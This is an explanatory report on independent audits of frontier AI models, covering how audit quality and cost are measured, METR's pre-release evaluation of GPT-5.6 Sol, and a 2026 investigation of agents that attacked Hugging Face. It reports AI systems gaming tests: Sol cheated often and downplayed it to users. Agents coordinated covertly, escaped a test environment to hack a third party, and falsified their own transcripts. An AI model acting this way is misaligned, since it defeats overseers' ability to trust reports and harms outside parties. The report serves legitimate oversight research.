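# Independent third-party audits of frontier AI models: how developers and auditors work together, and what it costs

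## What a third-party audit is and how its quality and cost are measured

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a check of the developer's models, claims or practices by an organisation that the developer does not own or control. This organisation is called the auditor, though many sources use "evaluator" or "assessor". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those performing no more than a year behind the best. Auditors include small specialist bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception in models. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their use of outside evaluators while questions remained about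 the state of the science and the field's independence.

Much of this work happens shortly before a release. In a pre-deployment audit, the auditor finishes before customers or the public can use the model. This can be too late to prevent some harms, because developers often use a new model inside the company first. During this internal deployment, the model may write code or help with research, and staff may misuse it or thieves may steal it. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making, as well as the model.

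### How an audit differs from an evaluation, an internal audit and an inspection

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, for example by counting how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes. An auditor would also check whether the tested model is the one customers will get, whether the developer followed its own release rule after seeing the score, and whether the score supports the claim that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and "assessment" for any mixture of verification and evaluation. They define an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives other people assurance that a claim is accurate or that the developer meets a standard.

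Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a related distinction. Some outsiders generate facts, for example by trying to break into a developer's systems, while others analyse facts, most of which the company itself has supplied, to work out what they imply about risk. Shlegeris finds it odd that papers on auditing so often treat the two as one job. The skills differ, and he doubts that the people who attempt the break-in need to work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment.

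Internal audit has roots in the 1930s, and listed companies and banks now routinely have it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as a unit that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. It can therefore look deeper and more continuously than most outsiders. Even if the company hires an outside firm to do the work, internal audit serves the board, and the public may never learn what it found. Brundage and colleagues regard internal audit on its own as too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

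A government inspector acts for the state under legal powers, so a firm cannot choose a more lenient one. Some government testing of AI is closer to a third-party audit. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, but as of late 2025 developers took part voluntarily.

Researchers disagree about how much of the auditing the state should do itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine regulated settings and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the safety-critical tests that require access to the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts, and that a private system avoids giving one institution all oversight of AI.

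### Three functions of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, sorts outside assessments by what the developer gets from them: confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Suppose a developer claims that its model could not help someone make a biological weapon, and cites a test about the laboratory steps that experts consider hardest. An outside biologist can check whether the questions capture those steps and are at the right level of difficulty. The assessor can also rerun the test, or trace the argument from the score to the decision to release. METR traced an argument this way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first frontier AI audits in their sense. But a reviewer who only reads documents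 learns how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it does work. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical version of the model, and even then the results may differ because models give varying answers to the same question.

To check robustness, the outside auditor tests whether the developer's conclusion holds under a different method. Agreement between two teams using unrelated methods is better evidence than one team reaching the same answer twice. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams apply their own tests, including METR's time-horizon evaluation, which measures how long a task a model can handle without help. Attempts to break through a model's safeguards are also robustness checks.

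Supplementation fills a gap in the developer's staff. A company with few biologists may ask biosecurity specialists to design a test for it, or ask professional hackers whether a model's skills would matter in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such work serves more to add expertise or capacity than to judge safety claims. It is useful, but it is closer to contracting than to auditing, and a list of outside helpers does not show that anyone checked the developer's conclusions.

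### The steps of an engagement

Stein and colleagues divide any audit into three parts: developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it. In practice, the auditor and developer also negotiate around these parts, and an audit of a frontier developer has roughly six steps: agreeing on the scope, getting access, gathering evidence, judging it, going through the developer's review and publishing the results.

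The developer and auditor first agree on the scope, normally in a confidential contract that sets out which model and which risks the auditor will examine and what each side must do. A narrow scope can let a developer technically keep a promise while the serious risk goes unexamined, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry as they learn more. They also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Most audits are too short to cover everything. The French evaluation institute INESIA, in advice that the UK AI Security Institute summarises, tells evaluators to work out first which findings would affect a decision.

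Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Grey-box access lies between the two. For instance, the auditor might see the probabilities behind each output. Most outside evaluators in late 2025 had only black-box access. An audit's findings also depend on which version of the model is tested. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, versions saved during training, which may behave differently from the final product. To learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, an auditor needs a version without them.

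Much of the information an auditor needs is outside the model, in incident reports, decision logs and what employees remember. Developers can protect this material by lending auditors monitored computers or having them work on the premises. The most extensive form of this is an embedded auditor, whose staff work inside the developer for weeks or months, as METR's have at Anthropic.

Auditors gather evidence by running tests, reading documents and interviewing staff. Test results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently than it would elsewhere, or if it performs badly on purpose (sandbagging). A developer that can watch the tests may also train its next model on them, so Brundage and colleagues ask developers to promise not to view or keep test material without the auditor's consent.

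It is harder to write rules for judging the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum lists some common mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Deciding what to conclude when the developer has withheld something is more awkward. Financial auditors have standards for this, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow them and draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. Shlegeris thinks this can make an auditor less credible. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety, at first marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the scores less credible. An auditor who gives a best guess instead stays credible, but developers can then benefit from withholding damaging information.

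The developer reads a draft before publication so that it can correct factual errors. This is also when the auditor is under the most pressure. Many developers have a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the public report, and the same sentence may expose both a trade secret and a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's objections alongside the auditor's replies and sending disputes over redaction to arbitration.

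An audit may be published as a full report, a redacted one or a summary. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and let the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a default of maximum transparency, enough for other evaluators to judge the limits of the work and, where feasible, to repeat it. It makes exceptions for dangerous details, such as test questions about weapons. Shlegeris uses "evidence-laundering", which he does not mean as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on facts that the report leaves out. A reader who learns only that an auditor looked at private evidence and found nothing alarming has to trust the auditor, and so needs a way to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

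### Audit quality as finding and reporting

Accounting researchers have worked on that problem for decades. The definition they cite most comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. She defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. As a formula:

Q = d × r

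Here d is the chance that the auditor finds a problem that exists, and r is the chance that the auditor reports it once found. Their product is the chance that the auditor both finds and reports the problem. For an AI audit, the "breach" is a serious problem with a model, a safeguard or a company's conduct. The auditor's skill, time and access mostly determine d. Independence, the auditor's freedom from the developer's influence over its selection, pay, scope, methods and conclusions, affects r most directly.

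DeAngelo also had a theory of what keeps r high, which Simunic and Stein (1986) set out in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Auditing a new client is expensive, but it gets cheaper as the auditor learns the business. Auditors therefore bid below cost for the first year and recover the loss through later fees. This lets a client put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave, since the auditor would lose those later fees. The auditor also has a reason not to give in, because its other clients may leave if the deception comes out. Their fees act as a bond for good behaviour, so a large firm with many clients should be more independent than a small firm with few. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning curve was significant, and that DeAngelo's link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a problem was vague.

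Despite those doubts, the theory suggests a difficulty for frontier AI, where there are so few developers that an auditor has few other clients to serve as a bond. In other fields, independence rules often treat a client as too important once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor of frontier developers may find it hard to stay below such a limit. Auditors who take no fee still depend on developers for future access. A commenter on Shlegeris's notes described this as a choice between losing access and losing integrity. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning", but added that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers.

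Outsiders cannot observe d or r directly, because they see neither the flaws an auditor missed nor the findings it withheld. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) therefore studied audits that had gone wrong, using 141 enforcement releases from the US securities regulator and 153 class-action lawsuits. The most common allegation, in 200 cases, was that the auditor had failed to gather enough competent evidence, which is a failure of d. In 122 cases, the auditor was accused of lacking independence from the client, which threatens r. The paper also tested 14 indirect measures of quality that researchers commonly use. The best was the restatement, a company's later correction of its own accounts, which predicted all six of the most common allegations.

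Audits can look good or bad depending on how their quality is measured. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) judged US financial audits by how often the auditor's opinion turned out to be right, and found accuracy "extraordinarily high". Government-backed inspectors, who review how auditors did the work, had reported deficiency rates of 46 percent. Both findings can be true, because a careless audit of accurate accounts can still produce a correct opinion. AI audits have no established counterpart to the financial restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts, and a dangerous flaw in a model may take years to appear, or never appear. For now, outsiders have to judge AI audits largely by the auditors' access, time, staff and contract terms.

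### Efficiency, cooperation and who bears the costs

DeAngelo's formula leaves out cost. It also ignores false alarms, so an auditor who reported a serious problem every time would score well. Stein and colleagues address both omissions by defining audit quality as accuracy in assessing the relevant benefits and harms, and audit efficiency as keeping cost and delay low. Since an audit that finds nothing can be very cheap, efficiency is best compared by the money, staff time, computing power and delay required to reach a given quality. Stein and colleagues expect quality and efficiency to conflict, because public bodies and publicly appointed auditors tend to be more independent but less flexible, while an auditor chosen by the developer can move quickly but has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be chosen again.

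Close cooperation between auditor and developer mainly raises d. The developer's engineers can explain in ten minutes what an outsider might take a week to work out, or might never think to look for. Internal records can show whether staff followed the written policy, and free computing power lets the auditor run more tests. But close cooperation can also lower r. An auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill for the next engagement has a reason to soften a finding, even if the contract forbids tying payment to results. An auditor may also soften findings after working with friendly colleagues for months. The more confidential material the auditor has seen, the more there is for the developer to redact.

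The effects can also go in the opposite direction. An auditor who adopts the developer's methods along with its explanations may stop seeing what those methods miss, which lowers d. Checking a finding against internal records may make an auditor more confident about publishing it, which raises r. There is little data yet on how large any of these effects is in AI audits.

To carry out an audit, the auditor needs scarce specialists, new tests and enough security to protect the developer's secrets. The developer gives up engineers' time and computing power, and may lose some weeks of sales. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audits, rate audits of the model itself as the most expensive and the most disruptive to a release, with results that go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and their results last longer. They cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major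 model releases, so an audit that runs for months can take up most of that time.

Access also carries a security risk. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. Some cybersecurity tests deliberately use lowered safeguards.

Public price estimates are rough. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an engagement of several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest assurance level, and $1 million or more at the next level. They do not separate the auditor's costs from the developer's.

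### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each audited model has exactly one serious flaw, and person-weeks include both the auditor's and the developer's staff time. "Protected publication" means the auditor works just as closely with the developer but has a firm right to publish its findings.

| Type of audit | d | r | Q | Person-weeks | Person-weeks per reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
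| Arm's length | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 20 | about 53 |
| Close cooperation | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 50 | about 139 |
| Close cooperation with protected publication | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 50 | about 69 |

In a hundred arm's-length audits, the auditors find 40 flaws and report 38. In a hundred cooperative audits, they find 80 and report 36, so the public learns of two fewer flaws even though the auditors find twice as many. The developer may quietly fix some of the 44 unreported flaws, which would improve safety in a way Q does not capture, but outsiders can't tell which ones were fixed.

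If d is 0.8, a cooperative audit has a higher Q than an arm's-length one only if 0.8 × r is greater than 0.38, so r must exceed 0.475. In general, r in a cooperative audit must exceed the arm's-length Q divided by the cooperative d. If cooperation doubles the chance of discovery, it therefore keeps its advantage until r falls by half, from 0.95 to 0.475.

The last column divides person-weeks by Q, and the arm's-length audit takes the fewest person-weeks per reported flaw. No publication right could change this, because even if cooperative auditors reported everything they found, each reported flaw would take 62.5 person-weeks. The reason for doing more work has to be the harm that a missed flaw would do. Moving from the arm's-length audit to the protected one takes 30 extra person-weeks and raises Q by 0.34, or about 88 person-weeks for each additional flaw reported. That is worth it for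 a flaw that could help someone build a weapon, but probably not for a minor defect.

Hiring two arm's-length auditors would take only 40 person-weeks. At least one of them would report the flaw about 62 percent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, but two auditors who see the same outputs will tend to miss the same things. If a flaw shows up only in the developer's internal records, d is zero for both.

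## METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before release

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, ahead of its general release. METR wanted to know whether Sol could take over AI research and development, which it thinks could be a step towards people losing control of AI. The main test produced no usable result, because Sol cheated so often that its score depended on how METR counted the cheating. Using benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, METR (2026) still concluded in a June 26 post that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

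### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint of Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, which let it send requests to models running on OpenAI's computers. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and its updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, a broader assessment from earlier in the year.

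Most of this helps an auditor avoid specific mistakes. A model with its safeguards on can refuse a hacking task and so look incapable of it. An auditor can also waste days testing the wrong checkpoint, as METR did in November 2025 when it evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR received one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 OpenAI told METR that the second was final. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

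The Codex guide concerns the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools and passes the results back to it. A poor scaffold makes a model look weaker than it is. In the November evaluation, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse with Codex than with METR's own scaffold, and METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work. An outside evaluator who gets a result like that needs to know whether the setup caused it.

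The questionnaire covers matters that testing through an API cannot determine, such as whether training gave the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them. METR published no such summary for Sol.

### How the time-horizon measure works

METR's main test measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

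METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary one. It then tries out the model on a small set of practice tasks to find a scaffold that suits it. In the main test the model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

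P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours and a b of 1 would complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs.

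The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, though many readers think they refer to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always completed about a third and always failed another third. The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR times have no background in the project, so someone who knew it well would probably be faster.

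The time-horizon measure already had problems before METR evaluated Sol. The version METR used has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older models less (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

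The meaning of a longer horizon is also somewhat uncertain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

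### Three results from the same runs

METR says a model is cheating if it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. In some runs Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

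| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks. The upper bound of the last interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

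Each way of handling the cheating attempts relies on a questionable assumption. Counting them as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly had cheating been impossible, while counting them as successes gives it credit for skills it may not have. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

The results are so far apart because a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50 percent. In an invented example, a model completes 40 percent of 16-hour tasks when cheating counts as failure. With b equal to 1, its horizon is about 10.7 hours. Counting the cheating as success raises the completion rate to 90 percent and the horizon to 144 hours, though the model's behavior is the same. That horizon is far longer than the tasks on which METR trusts its measurements.

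Cheating had much less effect on METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, which did not affect METR's conclusion. For Sol, the choice of whether to count cheating as failure changes the horizon by a factor of about 24 or more.

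Even the 11.3-hour figure assumes that METR caught all the cheating. If it missed some, those runs count as honest successes and the figure is too high. Access to the raw reasoning probably helped METR detect cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, says that the UK AI Security Institute also tested Sol and found that Sol often described a strategy as cheating in its reasoning but played it down or omitted it in its message to the user. Monitors that had access only to the model's actions were much less reliable than those that had access to its reasoning.

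METR cautions that the amount of cheating depends partly on how the tester words the tasks and prompts. The UK institute's results are consistent with that. In its cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12 percent of samples, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour METR saw came from training that made the model more persistent.

### What METR's conclusion rested on

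METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It also concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework.

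METR did not name the benchmarks or publish the scores, so readers cannot check this step. OpenAI published its own results on tasks related to AI research. In one test, models had to find the causes of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that had each taken its researchers hours or days. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. OpenAI rated Sol below "High" for self-improvement, which is a stronger claim than the one METR supported because "High" is the lower of the two thresholds.

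The trend is weak evidence for this purpose. One reason to test a new model is to find out whether it has broken the trend, and an argument that assumes steady progress cannot show that it hasn't. The benchmark scores help somewhat, since a model that could do seven weeks' work would probably have stood out on other tests too. METR's conclusion therefore seems likely to be right, although METR's own test contributed little to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's report, also thought it safe to rule out the Critical level.

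OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, such as a systematic pursuit of power. It credited OpenAI's monitoring and its policy of not training the model on its chain of thought, since such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

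Mowshowitz called this a valid point but noted that Sol's cheating was blatant and easy to catch. Transformer cited an Apollo Research result that further complicates the point. Sol's output mentioned that the model might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised the tests less often, or recognised them without writing it down.

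The critics have the stronger argument, because catching clumsy misconduct is poor evidence that a developer would catch careful misconduct. METR conceded much of this point. It wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not determine whether they had, since that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

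### The terms of the evaluation

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR was free to publish anything based only on information that had become public, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would review the post for confidential material, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR said the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other change it considered problematic.

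There is no reason to doubt that statement, but it covers only this post. If METR had reached a harsher conclusion and OpenAI had blocked it, the public might have seen a shorter post or none at all. OpenAI's right most affected the most important part of the evaluation, METR's conclusion about risk, because that conclusion rested partly on what OpenAI had told METR in private. METR could repeat the time-horizon test, by contrast, once Sol was public.

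*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. The secrecy also means that fewer colleagues within METR can question the work, because METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026).

METR defended the informal arrangement, arguing that developers can share technical details more readily if they know the details will stay confidential. It also thought it reasonable for developers to check a report for secrets included by accident. METR wanted to try out how third-party evaluations could work before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship. But it warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or rely on METR to provide it.

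METR has given similar warnings for years. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. Publishing a post on Sol was a clear advance, but recent progress has been slower. The post's note on independence is almost word for word the one in METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report seven months earlier. OpenAI is not unusual. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

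Informal arrangements are easier to defend while everyone treats the work as a trial. OpenAI's system card lists the evaluation under "External Evaluations" and reports METR's doubts about the measurement as well as its conclusion. The card links to the full post, but the card's summary omits the three figures, OpenAI's right to block conclusions and METR's warning about oversight. Someone who read only the card could easily mistake the evaluation for an independent check, which METR said it was not.

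### What more access solved and what it could not

METR's access addressed several problems in earlier evaluations. OpenAI gave METR the final model, which METR could test without safeguards and whose reasoning it could read. METR also learned from the incident reports about conduct that its own tests might never have produced.

To fix the test itself, METR needed more long tasks that are hard to cheat on and more people to time on them, which greater access to Sol could not provide. The shortage would have mattered even if Sol had never cheated. Earlier in June, METR (2026) had run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. As with Sol, METR relied partly on the trend and on a small amount of information from the developer.

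After that, METR relied more on developers' evidence. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented this with its own tests, for which it had 10 business days of access. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update, reported that models' abilities in AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Using the developer's results is quicker than building new tests, but the auditor then has to judge evidence that the developer produced and may have selected.

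Some questions require access to the company as well as the model. OpenAI tested how Sol would behave when used inside the company by rerunning real coding tasks from its employees. Transformer reported that in about one task in 400, Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. METR could not have repeated this through an API, because the test depends on records of OpenAI's internal work. METR also could not find out how much similar behaviour OpenAI's monitoring had missed.

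## The six-day investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal hacking test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages and carried out the attack together, mostly between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

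### The terms OpenAI and METR agreed

After OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, other AI executives pressed it for details, including how the main model had justified its behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its account of what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The two organizations published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

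METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on July 29, and work began that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in total.

The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI added the last question. The other six resemble questions in a post METR had published the day before on how outsiders might investigate such an incident.

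The agreement did not cover three questions from that post: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, though nearly everything METR read dated from July 7 or later.

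METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models, mainly to read the records. This was about $22,000 per researcher per day on site. The credits alone were worth as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire engagement at their lowest assurance level to cost.

METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR paraphrased some of the other excerpts and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing,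 but they have to trust METR about how much it matters.

### The records METR saw

METR's two main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. METR also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for each dataset.

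At first the investigators had far less material. OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and METR could not tell what that search had left out.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | Estimated share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | about 80, later about 285 | about 150,000, later 1.2 million | not yet known |
| August 5–6 | about 285 | 1.2 million | roughly 30% |
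| August 15–16 | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | a bit over 90% |

During the second visit, METR sampled 15 messages about the attack and could find the writers of only three in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and arrived at the 30 percent figure. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts that matched a simple search for the message board's location. METR then checked 100 random messages and, for 99 of them, found the agent that had probably written the message.

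It concluded from this that the agents in its dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That slightly overstates what a sample of 100 can show, because a single miss is compatible with a true share of about 94.5 percent. Coverage of the activity itself was lower because many transcripts had gaps.

The extra visits changed the findings. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. It learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed.

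Even with more visits, METR could not have gotten access to the main model, an internal research model that ran about 95 percent of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol ran most or all of the others. On July 28, the day before the agreement, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model. It told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either.

### How many agents took part, and why

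About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. The participation figures are approximate because they come from an AI classifier run on the transcripts. By the afternoon of July 11, most messages on the board were about the attack, which is also consistent with wide participation.

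METR found that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information that would help them fool an automated scorer. OpenAI had said in July that they did it to get the test's solutions. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break in the required way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to forge the answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the forged answers would have passed.

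To study motives, METR used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labelled 97 as interested in the scorer. It labelled this as the main motive for about 60 percent, and labelled about 30 percent as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and said the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence is good enough to correct OpenAI's July account, but the 60–30 split could easily change if someone checked the labels by hand. OpenAI's final account also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, although METR's work partly informed that account.

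Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR's scan found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent had faked part of the record, for example by appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones, which would be hard to spot by design. The agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people, as opposed to the scorer, but METR again warned that its scans could have missed stronger cases.

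The researchers could not read most of this material themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Sol's reports came to well over a thousand pages, and some contained errors. In one analysis Sol overlooked a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave malicious code an innocent description, and Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive.

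Sol was also one of the models that had carried out the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying about the transcripts but was not confident that it would have noticed. Misreporting by Sol would matter much more for some findings than for others. The total would still be about 1,200 if Sol had overlooked a few dozen participants, but METR's impression that the agents rarely tried to evade people would be wrong if Sol had overlooked a few serious attempts to deceive OpenAI's staff.

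### What the design could not show

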